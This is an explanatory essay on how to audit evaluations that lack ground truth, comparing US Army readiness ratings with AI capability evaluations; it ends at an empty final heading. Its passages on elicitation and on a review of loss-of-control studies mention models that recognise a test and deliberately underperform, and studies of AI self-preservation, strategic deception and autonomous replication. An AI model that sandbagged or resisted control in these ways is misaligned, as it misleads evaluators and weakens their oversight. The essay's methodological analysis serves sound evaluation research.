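# Validating evaluation methods without ground truth, and auditing the evaluators

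## What is audited, and why the true answer is missing

An evaluation uses observed performance to judge performance that nobody has observed yet. A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and judges how safely they will drive for years. In most fields, people can eventually check such judgements against what happened. Crash records, for example, show how well driving tests pick out safe drivers. Some evaluations can't be checked this way, or can't be checked before someone has to act on the result. Armies grade their units in peacetime, without seeing them fight. AI companies test whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks, and they decide whether to release it before anyone has tried to use it that way.

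Ground truth is the real performance that an evaluation is meant to measure or predict, such as conduct in war or behaviour in actual use. An evaluation method consists of the tasks, conditions, scoring rules and decision thresholds that turn observed performance into a rating, and the evaluator is the person or body that applies it. An auditor checks either against stated criteria. With ground truth, the auditor can compare past ratings with outcomes and count the errors. Without it, the auditor has to rely on less direct evidence, and how good that evidence can be depends on how the ratings are produced and why the outcomes are missing.

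### How a US Army unit gets a readiness rating

The US Department of Defense defines readiness as the ability of its forces to fight and meet the demands of their missions, according to *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020), a guide for members of Congress. Years can pass without anyone seeing whether a unit has that ability, so the Army bases its ratings on what it can observe in peacetime. *Army Training* (GAO, 1991), an audit by the agency that checks federal programmes for Congress, describes how the Army rated its battalions at the end of the Cold War.

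No unit can stay at its peak in every task, so the commander began by listing the mission-essential tasks, the ones on which the unit's wartime mission depended. For a mechanized infantry battalion, these included attacking, defending, using artillery and mortar support, and operating under chemical attack. The Army had published 167 documents setting out the conditions and standards for each task for many types of unit, and was planning or writing another 272. Units mostly evaluated themselves, during training at their home stations. At least every 18 months, the next higher command formally evaluated the unit against the published standards on some of its essential tasks.

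The commander then graded each task. "Trained" meant that the unit could do the task to standard without significant shortcomings. "Needs practice" meant that it had some shortcomings, but none severe enough to require complete retraining. "Untrained" meant that it could not do the task to standard. Under the regulations, the commander decided what counted as "significant", "some" or "severe". One artillery commander graded four of the seven parts of providing fire support as "needs practice" but the whole task as "trained".

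Finally, the commander weighed the task grades together with other factors, such as the qualifications of the unit's leaders, and estimated how many days the unit would need to become fully trained in all its essential tasks. C-1 meant 0 to 14 days, C-2 meant 15 to 28, C-3 meant 29 to 42 and C-4 meant more than 42. The training rating was therefore a forecast, not a record of anything the battalion had done. The commander combined it with similar assessments of personnel and equipment to produce an overall level, which was reported every month. The reports went up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and national leaders used them in deciding which forces to send in a crisis.

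Current reporting separates what a unit has from what it can do. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021), the resource rating still runs from C-1 to C-4 and equals the lowest of four indicators (personnel, equipment availability, equipment condition and training), while the mission capability rating is a commander's "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" on whether the unit can do its tasks to standard. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022), units report on both the capabilities they were designed to have and their assigned missions.

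The training indicator now also comes with a formula. As Herrera sets it out, each essential task earns 3 points if the commander grades it trained, 2 if it needs practice and 1 if it is untrained, and the total becomes a percentage of the maximum:

training percentage = 100 × (sum of points) ÷ (3 × number of tasks)

A unit with five tasks graded trained, needs practice, trained, untrained and needs practice has 11 points out of 15, or 73.3 percent. That would normally give the second-best training level, T-2, but a single untrained task lowers the unit to T-3. The grades are judgements, and if the commander reconsiders the untrained task and decides that it only needs practice, the total rises to 12 out of 15, the penalty disappears, and the unit is at T-2 or better. If its other three indicators are at 1, that one changed opinion moves its overall rating from C-3 to at least C-2. The commander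 may also adjust the overall rating directly, and no formula converts the task assessments into the "yes" or "no" for a mission.

### How an AI capability evaluation produces a result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, rather than what it usually does. The most common form is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software presents and scores. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to such tests in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It also says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", so an auditor will often find no settled procedure to hold an evaluator to.

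Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one developer's cyber evaluation, whose tasks were "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Three sets, at roughly undergraduate, graduate and professional difficulty, mainly tested whether the model could carry out attacks on its own. Eight further challenges tested how much the model could help a human attacker, and covered reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security (roughly, not getting caught).

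The evaluator then has to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools and training, a process called elicitation. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the elicitation may have been poor. Elicitation is harder with agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by taking many steps and using software tools. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, mostly leaves agents to other documents because agents raise extra questions, including how to design the software around the model and how to set up the isolated environment in which it works.

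Models also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run each task several times. How they use the repeats is part of the scoring rule and can change the result a lot. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the scores on smaller benchmarks are averages over several trials. The score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad comes from single attempts, while the other results from the same mathematics site are best-of-32. A model that solves a certain problem on one attempt in ten will solve it about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³²) if it gets 32 independent attempts and something reliably picks out the best. Both figures are correct, and which one a decision-maker needs depends on whether a real user would have one try or many.

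The last element is a threshold that triggers a decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for areas such as cyber attack and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ties them to protective measures. In the 2025 version, these were security measures against theft of the model and deployment measures such as detecting and filtering misuse. Developers usually want warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, so they put an alert threshold below it. In the cyber evaluation that the Future of Life Institute summarised, the model reached neither of the two capability levels under test but crossed the alert threshold for one of them. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April 2026 revision of the framework added "tracked" levels, which start an assessment and some mitigation before a model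 reaches a critical level.

### Why ground truth is missing

Often the true answer is missing because the event has not happened yet. The US military can count its deployable troops and working aircraft, but Oliverio (2026), in *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?*, reports that defence experts see no good way to tell whether a force will adapt if a future war differs from what the military expected. A war would show this, but only after people had to choose which units to send. An AI developer likewise has to decide whether to release a model before seeing how it performs in use. Evidence from past wars and past models helps only to the extent that the next ones resemble them.

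Other events are too dangerous to stage, so evaluators can only observe performance on a substitute. Military exercises cannot expose soldiers to nerve agent to test whether they put their masks on in time, and the substitutes they use can be poor. GAO watched one unit simulate contaminated ground by putting warning cards on the ground and the trees, but the exercise took place at night and the soldiers could not see the cards. Capture-the-flag puzzles are substitutes too, since no responsible developer would let a model attack a working hospital network to find out whether it could.

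A different problem arises when the events do occur, but too rarely to support a conclusion. One example is the Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026) gives a Marine Corps rate of about 8.58 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours for fiscal years 2015 to 2022. The Navy, which began operating its own version in fiscal 2021, had none through fiscal 2024. But a fleet with exactly the Marine Corps rate would have about a 42 percent chance of flying its first 10,000 hours without a serious accident, assuming that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. That chance would fall below 5 percent only after roughly 35,000 hours. The Marine Corps average also rose to 13.93 in fiscal 2023 and 2024, so the rate used for comparison is not fixed. A few years without a serious accident would therefore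 not strongly confirm an evaluator's judgement that the Navy's aircraft was safe.

The remaining obstacle is that people act on the rating, which changes the outcome that would have tested it. Commanders and national leaders use readiness ratings to choose which forces to send, and Herrera notes that Congress frequently uses them to decide how much money defence needs. Suppose that a battalion rated C-4 stays at home, gets more money and trains for three months. If it later fights well, nobody learns whether the C-4 was right, because the battalion has changed since it was rated. The units that went straight to war mostly had good ratings, so their record is little help in judging whether the scale can tell a good unit from a bad one. AI thresholds have the same effect. If a developer adds safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold and no attack follows, nobody learns whether the safeguards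 worked or the model was never dangerous.

This last obstacle is the hardest to overcome. A war may eventually happen, and enough flying will yield a usable accident rate, but neither shows what would have happened if everyone had ignored the rating. The direct way to find out would be to ignore some ratings at random, but no government or company could defend sending unready battalions to fight or releasing flagged models without safeguards.

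### Consistent application, reliability and validity

A method's consistent application, reliability and validity are easy to confuse, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. Consistent application means that different evaluators follow the same written procedure in the same way. Reliability is the degree to which repeated assessments of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score.

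An invented example is a test of whether a platoon could survive a chemical attack. The platoon stands in a lit hall with masks at the belt. The evaluator calls "gas", starts a stopwatch and stops it when the last soldier has a mask on. Anything under 15 seconds is a pass. Every evaluator follows the instruction sheet exactly, so the test is applied consistently. The platoon takes 11 seconds on Monday, 12 on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday with a different evaluator, so the test looks reliable. But in a real attack nobody calls "gas", the soldiers may be asleep or in the dark, and the hard part is noticing the gas. If the platoon would need 40 seconds under those conditions, a pass is poor evidence that it would survive, and repeating the test in the hall will not reveal the problem. The same score might still be valid for a more modest purpose, such as deciding who needs more practice with the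 straps.

There is a standard way to write this down. In classical test theory, which comes from the study of human examinations, an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average out to zero, so the mean of many repetitions approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems break this assumption, because the phrasing of a question (x), the model's settings (h) and the surrounding context (c) can each shift performance in a systematic way:

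φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Running the same prompt a thousand times shrinks the average of ε but doesn't change the other terms, so the runs may produce very similar scores that are all wrong about the model's ability. In the platoon's case, the lit hall and the shouted warning have the same effect as g(c), taking about 29 seconds off the time on every repetition.

Applying definitions consistently does not guarantee reliability either. Two commanders could follow the Army's 1991 definitions and still grade the same battalion differently, because one considers a shortcoming "significant" and the other does not. The everyday meaning of "reliable" adds to the confusion. When GAO concluded in 1991 that Army evaluations were "not always reliable", it meant roughly that users should not trust them. Much of its complaint was about validity, because training at home stations was too unrealistic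 to support conclusions about war.

### A result, a method or an evaluator

An auditor also has to decide what to audit. The audit may cover a single result, such as one battalion's C-1 for April or one model's score on a cyber benchmark. It may cover the method, meaning the task list, definitions and thresholds applied to every battalion or model. Or it may cover the evaluator, whose competence and independence affect all of its results. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction, with separate standards for the qualifications of evaluation teams, for selecting or building suitable evaluations, and for conducting them rigorously.

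A verdict on one of these does not carry over to the others. If a scoring script has marked correct answers as wrong, the model's score must be discarded, but the benchmark may be fine and the evaluator may have made an honest mistake. If "needs practice" is too vague a category, every rating that uses it is in doubt, even one from a conscientious commander. A correct result does not show that the evaluator was careful, because a careless one can be right by luck. The evaluator deserves particular attention in these two fields because the rated party often does the rating. Army commanders report on their own units, and Google DeepMind, like other developers, runs evaluations on its own models.

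Missing ground truth hampers some parts of this work more than others. An auditor can recompute a battalion's training percentage from its task grades, or a benchmark score from the stored answers, without knowing how the battalion would fight or what the model would do for a criminal. An auditor can also inspect evaluators' qualifications and financial ties without ground truth. It is harder to determine whether the ratings mean what their users take them to mean, and an auditor cannot begin to do so until someone has defined what the ratings mean.

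## Stating what a score is meant to show

An auditor begins by writing down the claim that a score is supposed to support. People often skip this step because they think they already know what the score means. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) shows why the step matters with the example of an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes from its score that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the score, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad results provide little evidence of either.

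To work out what evidence a claim needs, Salaudeen and colleagues ask what the claim is about, and whether the evaluator measured that or something else. A claim may be about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. Or it may be about a construct, an abstract quality that can only be inferred, such as mathematical reasoning. The further the claim is from what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. An evaluator who tests a model on textbook questions, and makes a claim only about such questions, mainly has to show that the sample covers the material and that the result would hold in other conditions. A claim about a different criterion needs evidence that the measured criterion predicts it. A claim about a construct needs evidence that the test captures that quality, and not something that merely tends to accompany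 it.

The claim that a platoon can put its masks on within 15 seconds in a lit hall is about a criterion, and timing the platoon with a stopwatch is nearly enough to verify it. The broader claim that the platoon is ready for a chemical attack is about a construct, and it needs much more evidence than those times. An auditor who finds the broad claim unsupported can often recommend the narrow one instead of rejecting the evaluation.

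### Ready for what?

Nobody can check whether a unit is "ready" until the claim is made more specific. In a 1995 book on military readiness, the political scientist Richard Betts asked ready for when, ready for what, and readiness of what. A battalion trained to stop tanks in open country may be unready to hold a city, and one that could fight well next month may be unable to leave this week. The Army's current reports address part of this, since each unit reports separately on its designed capabilities and its assigned missions. But a C-1 rating alone doesn't specify an enemy, place or length of campaign. An auditor would want something closer to "within 14 days, this battalion could defend a five-kilometre front against an armoured brigade for three days, with its present people and equipment", because each of those details affects what would count as evidence for the claim.

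Claims about AI have similar gaps. "This model cannot seriously help a cyber attacker" leaves open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, how well the target is defended, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the loose idea behind a word, the explicit definition adopted for a purpose, the instrument, and the measurements it produces. They argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give an example of why the skipped definition matters. A single test of "mathematical ability" is unlikely to suit both a software engineer who wants to predict how accurate a model will be in one application and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model with human thinking.

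The auditor should work out the missing definition with the people who will act on the rating, because those people know what they need it for. They should all agree on the definition before seeing the results, so that they can't pick one that the battalion or the model happens to satisfy.

### Validity without a criterion

Psychologists had to validate tests without ground truth long before AI evaluators did. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the familiar kind of validation, in which an investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of what the test should predict, and computes the correlation. This works for a test that selects trainee pilots, because the investigator can check who later passes flight school, but not for a test of a quality such as intelligence, because no other measurement counts as the true answer.

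Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to test the theory around the construct. The investigator sets out how the construct should relate to other qualities and to observable things, a set of relations they called a nomological network, and then checks the predictions that follow. If a readiness rating measures readiness, for example, it should fall when a battalion loses many experienced sergeants and rise after weeks of hard training. Battalions with high ratings should do better against a skilled opponent. The rating should not depend on whether the commander is up for promotion. Each prediction that holds gives the rating some support. When one fails, the fault may lie in the rating, the theory or the way the investigator ran the check, and the failure alone does not show which. AI evaluators face an added difficulty because, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, their field still lacks an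 explicit network of this kind for its own constructs.

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never a test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, built a unified theory of validity around this idea in the 1980s and 1990s. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) summarises his theory as treating the various "types" of validity as ways of gathering evidence for the intended interpretations and uses. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of the judgement. An auditor who follows Messick can reach a useful verdict without ground truth, such as "the evidence supports using this rating to decide who needs more training, but not to decide who can go to war". The verdict is a matter of degree, and new evidence can change it.

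Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected this approach. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results, whether or not anyone has evidence of this. An auditor who accepts this definition has to explain how the attribute produces the score, because correlations alone cannot establish validity. This is easy for a battalion's personnel numbers, because an honest count goes down when soldiers leave, but much harder for readiness as a whole. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not vary together. If readiness is a similar composite, no single attribute causes the rating, and the auditor can validate only the components.

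The causal definition also draws attention to problems that correlations can hide. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers use statistics to extract underlying "capabilities" from many benchmark scores, the results are often stand-ins for model size. And if a model has the ability being tested but recognises the test and deliberately does badly, that ability is not determining its score.

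Each view creates a problem for an auditor. Under Messick's view, an auditor can mistake many loosely relevant correlations for strong support. Under Borsboom and colleagues' view, an auditor might never be able to call an overall readiness rating valid, and leaders would still have to choose which battalion to send. The sensible course is to judge how strongly the evidence supports a stated use, as Messick would, but to give little weight to any correlation that nobody can explain causally.

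### A chain of inferences

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned Messick's general idea into a procedure. In work that began in 1992, he proposed that evaluators list every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then look for evidence for and against each one. Later versions of the procedure have four inferences. Scoring goes from the performance to a score, and generalization goes from that score to the expected score over many similar tests. Extrapolation goes from performance on such tests to performance in the real setting, and decision goes from there to an action. The table applies these four inferences to two claims, using the Army's 1991 training rating, in which C-1 meant that the battalion needed at most 14 days to become fully trained.

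| Inference | "This battalion is C-1" | "This model is below the dangerous-capability threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | What evaluators saw in training justifies the task grades and the C-1. | What the model did on each attempt justifies the marks and the total. |
| Generalization | The battalion would earn similar grades on another day, from another evaluator, in similar exercises. | The model would do about as badly with more attempts and on other tasks of the same kind. |
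| Extrapolation | A battalion that does well in such exercises would do well in war. | A model that fails such tasks would also fail to give a real attacker serious help. |
| Decision | Leaders should send this battalion before one with a lower rating. | The developer can release this model without extra safeguards. |

The argument fails if any one inference fails. If an auditor gives each of the four a 90 percent chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 percent. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, uses similar arithmetic for tests of AI agents. If an evaluation loses 30 percent of the valid signal in generating the tasks, 20 percent in simulating the users and 25 percent in judging the results, at most 42 percent remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and could not quantify the judging stage for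 any of the benchmark set-ups examined.

#### The battalion

An auditor can test much of the scoring inference by recomputing the totals and having another evaluator grade the same exercise, but recomputing cannot show that the formula combines the grades sensibly. Under the current points system, a battalion with four tasks graded trained and one untrained gets 13 points out of 15, and so does a battalion with three graded trained and two needing practice. If the mission requires all five tasks, the battalion that cannot do one of them may be much less prepared. Jo and Wilson describe the same choice in models of ability, where a question may require every one of several skills or only any one of them. The Army's extra penalty for an untrained task is closer to requiring every one. Defending that choice requires an argument about how the mission works.

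The Army can also test generalization by repeating the exercise at night, on different ground and with different evaluators, and seeing whether the grades change. Repeating it is expensive, and the results go out of date as soldiers leave and skills fade. A repeat six months later is partly a test of a different battalion.

The literal claim of a C-1 rating can also be tested. An auditor could choose C-1 battalions at random, give each one 14 days to train, and then have outside evaluators test every essential task. But leaders who choose which forces to send rely on a larger claim, that the battalion would do well in war. Exercises against a skilled opposing force can test part of that claim. The rest needs an argument that the differences between the hardest exercise and a war, such as fear, casualties and an enemy with new weapons, would not change which battalions do well.

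When checking the decision, an auditor can observe whether leaders use the rating as its designers intended. The choice of cut-off has to be justified by argument, and the right cut-off depends on the war. If an enemy gives ten days' warning, a battalion that needs 14 days of training is not ready, even though its C-1 rating is correct.

#### The model

The claim about the model is harder to support because it is negative. A single clear success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it).

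Scoring errors can overstate or understate a model's capability. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. For a safety claim, understating capability is more dangerous, because a broken task or a marking script that rejects correct solutions makes a capable model look harmless. An auditor can test for both kinds of error by submitting attempts whose correct marks are already known.

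Part of the generalization inference is statistical. If a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a difficult hacking task, and the attempts are independent, a true success rate of up to about 4.9 percent is still consistent with that result at the 95 percent confidence level. An attacker whose model succeeded 4.9 percent of the time would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. More attempts in the evaluation would narrow the range, but they would provide no evidence about tasks the evaluator left out. The auditor also has to compare the task list with the ways an attack could happen and argue that nothing important is missing.

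Extrapolation depends heavily on elicitation, so an auditor can ask an independent team to spend more time and money on elicitation. The claim becomes more credible if the score hardly changes, but a large increase means the original result was too low. This check can't show what a determined attacker could achieve next year with tools that do not exist yet, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Those points need arguments, and a careful auditor would give those arguments an expiry date.

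The decision depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of a wrong classification. An alert threshold below the dangerous level gives some protection, and an auditor can compare that margin with how much extra elicitation has raised scores in the past. How much remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgement, so a developer should state it openly and not present it as a test result.

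### Checking a measure without already having one

Extrapolation is hard to check because the problem is circular. An auditor would like to compare a readiness rating with actual readiness, but the rating exists because nobody can observe readiness directly. AI evaluators have the same problem. The usual way to check a new test is to compare it with a validated test of the same thing, but Desai and colleagues observe that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one because both are wrong.

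The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang examined an earlier case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it gets hotter. To read a temperature T from the volume V of the mercury, its maker needs to know the function f in

T = f(V)

Finding f, the relation between the mercury's volume and its temperature, directly requires a thermometer that already works, because the volume has to be recorded at known temperatures. Thermometer makers could agree to call the freezing point of water 0 and its boiling point 100, but they had no independent way to check whether the halfway mark on the tube was really 50 degrees, and thermometers filled with different fluids gave different readings there.

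In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. A body can have only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type must agree. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. They matched at the freezing and boiling points, where their makers had calibrated them, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures because the glasses expanded differently. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

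The test could rule out mercury as a precise standard, but it could not prove air correct. If air expanded unevenly as it warmed, every air thermometer would have the same error, and they would still agree. Caban makes a similar point about testing AI agents with simulated users. If the simulation is unrealistic, a panel of judges can agree perfectly about how an agent performed in it, but their agreement is not evidence of how the agent would treat real users. Two officers who learned the same doctrine and watched the same unrealistic exercise can likewise agree on a wrong grade.

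Shared errors of this kind do seem to occur in AI testing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of the benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the rest ranked the models. In one analysis, which covered benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Two benchmarks could agree because both use an AI model to grade free-form answers, so agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common.

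Scientists eventually got out of the circle. In Chang's account, they began with the sense of touch, which was good enough to show that certain instruments responded to heat. They then used those instruments to correct the sense of touch, and better instruments to correct the earlier ones. Later, physicists used Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature to make small corrections to the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn from it to improve the standard.

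An auditor can start the same way, from judgements that almost nobody disputes. A battalion whose vehicles don't start isn't ready to attack, so any rating scheme that grades it C-1 needs correcting. But temperature was an easier case, because water always freezes at the same point under the same pressure. Battalions and models keep changing, and there is no agreed level of readiness or hacking ability to serve as a fixed point. Kelvin also had a well-developed theory of heat to draw on, and there is no comparable theory of either.

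### What reviewers found when they checked AI evaluations

Two reviews have examined how well AI evaluations support the claims people base on them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models, selected from 46,114 papers published at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its makers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and defended their conclusions.

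Many of the weaknesses begin with how the claim is stated. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". In 61.2 percent, the phenomenon combined several abilities, which raises the question, as a readiness rating does, of whether unlike things can be added together.

The evidence for generalization was weaker. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3 percent, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0 percent, some did. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

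Extrapolation had the least support. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 percent of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, though some of that evidence was only an argument that the design reflected what users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that many common capability evaluations give limited insight into real-world performance because they are outdated, too narrow, or contain questions that models have trained on.

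Bean and colleagues' percentages describe what researchers reported in their papers, and a benchmark can be better than the paper about it. The reviewers also disagreed at times. On 46 papers with two reviewers, average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That leaves some doubt about whether a particular definition is "contested", but such modest disagreement could hardly turn 16 percent into a large majority. Because the sample consists of academic benchmarks, it is weaker evidence about the private tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities.

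*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines research closer to those tests. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The paper assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model making and maintaining copies of itself). Some studies covered several properties, giving 25 study-property pairs. Three of the authors independently rated each pair, using part of Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. They asked whether the study measured the intended property (construct validity), whether it covered all the important aspects (content validity) and whether its findings would hold in real use (external validity). The possible ratings were "reasonable",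 "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.

Seven of the 25 pairs were rated reasonable on construct validity, one on content validity, and none on external validity, where 24 were rated "caution" and one "insufficient". A study of self-preservation illustrates the difficulty. It put 16 models in staged crises where a model could keep pursuing its goal only by taking a harmful action. A model that took the action may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may have been solving the puzzle in the only way the study allowed.

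The raters gave identical ratings in only 60 percent of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was low at 0.24. A statistic designed for data in which one answer dominates gave 0.67, and 78.7 percent of all individual ratings here were "caution". The result for external validity holds whichever statistic is better, since only two of the 75 individual ratings on that question were "reasonable". But a scale that puts 24 of 25 cases in the same category does little to distinguish better studies from worse ones. The raters were also not fully independent, because they had access to some of the same AI-written assessments of the studies.

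Their overall conclusion is more fragile. Uuk and colleagues combined the ratings with the direction of each study's findings and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. For situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, the verdict ranged from "highly implausible" with strict ratings to "weakly plausible" with generous ones. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the verdicts do not describe current models. The circular problem also appears here. Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity because no gold-standard measures exist for these properties, and they acknowledge that nobody can validate their rules for combining the ratings without an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is.

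Uuk and colleagues add that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties if researchers act responsibly. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would give a model a real chance to copy itself onto computers that the researchers do not control. If the model succeeded, the test would have caused the event it was meant to warn about. Researchers can make an isolated test more realistic, but they have to stop short of giving the model that chance. Monitoring models after release can supply some of the missing evidence, but Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to their cause or recover from them.

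A regulator who demands high external validity before acting on a danger may never act on the worst dangers. A developer cannot treat the lack of realistic evidence as a sign that a model is safe, because that evidence would also be missing for a dangerous model. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. Regulators should make that adjustment when deciding whether to act, where they can choose to accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is severe or irreversible. An auditor should still grade the evidence as weak, because raising the grade to match the stakes would hide how little is known about the risk.

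## Checking that the method was applied as written

Once the claim is written down, the auditor can check without ground truth whether the evaluators followed the method that is supposed to support it.

The auditor first gets the version of the written method that was in force when the evaluators made the ratings, and looks for criteria that two careful people could apply differently. Next, the auditor draws a sample of completed assessments and recalculates each rating from the underlying records, such as personnel rolls, repair logs or a model's stored answers. If 5 percent of assessments contain an error, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one assessment with an error. The auditor should draw the sample, because evaluators who choose their own examples can leave out the bad ones.

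Some of the differences will be mistakes, and others will be overrides, where someone changed the calculated result or left out some of the data. The auditor lists every override, with the person who made it, the reason given and the rating that would have stood without it, and counts whom the overrides favoured. Suppose that commanders overrode 16 ratings and raised 14 of them. If they were equally likely to raise or lower a rating, they would raise 14 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since commanders may mainly override ratings that leave out some recent training, but the auditor should read those 14 reasons closely and also look for battalions that the formula rated too high and nobody corrected.

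### Readiness reports and their own rules

In 2003, GAO found problems with the rules themselves. The Department of Defense reported readiness in bands at least 10 percentage points wide, and the top personnel rating covered units with 90 to 100 percent of the people they needed. A battalion that needs 500 people would get that rating with 450 but lose it with 449. Evaluators can follow such a rule exactly, but the department did not have to share the actual percentages with outsiders, so Congress could not recalculate a rating or see a unit fall from 100 percent to 90.

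Other criteria were too vague to follow. The department had to report how much time units spent on deployment and on training away from home. Its plan said that too much or too little could signal a readiness problem, but the department never defined either amount. GAO also compared the department's quarterly reports with the 19 indicators that Congress had required and found eight missing. The department gave explanations, such as the lack of existing data on morale, but the law still required the indicators.

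GAO made a fuller check in 2011, after the Army and Marine Corps had rewritten their reporting rules. Its auditors compared the two services' readiness data with the written rules and visited 33 Army units and 20 Marine Corps units to ask how they prepared their reports. The visits helped explain why the numbers were wrong, but they can't show how common a problem was because the auditors picked the units by judgement.

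The data showed that 1,395 of 2,838 Marine Corps reports (49 percent) were late, but 56 percent of those were no more than four days late. Only 80 were more than 30 days late.

Contradictory ratings were a more serious problem. Marine Corps rules required a unit at C-1 or C-2 to answer "yes" or "qualified yes" on whether it could do its mission, and a unit at C-3 or below to answer "no". Depending on the month, 24 to 33 percent of units broke this rule. In the Army, about 15 percent of the units that reported C-4 each month also gave a capability rating that Army guidance called inconsistent and illogical.

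The visits and interviews suggested some reasons. Marine Corps headquarters officials thought a "qualified" rating meant a unit had trained for a mission but had not been certified. Some units thought it meant they had not trained for the mission but should be able to do it. Some Army units counted the soldiers they had, while others copied the number from an official staffing document even when it was wrong. One Army unit prepared its report for 15 January on 14 December, although the rules required figures projected to the 15th.

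Both services already had internal reviews, but their officials admitted that these were incomplete and had let inconsistent data through. The Army had a checklist for commanders but did not require them to use it. The reporting software warned users about some contradictions but accepted the reports anyway. GAO suggested that the software could block such reports. This would be cheap, but a commander whose report is blocked could change whichever rating is easier to change, so the two ratings would agree without either becoming more accurate. The Department of Defense rejected GAO's recommendations and said its controls were adequate.

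### Who gained from the F-35 adjustments

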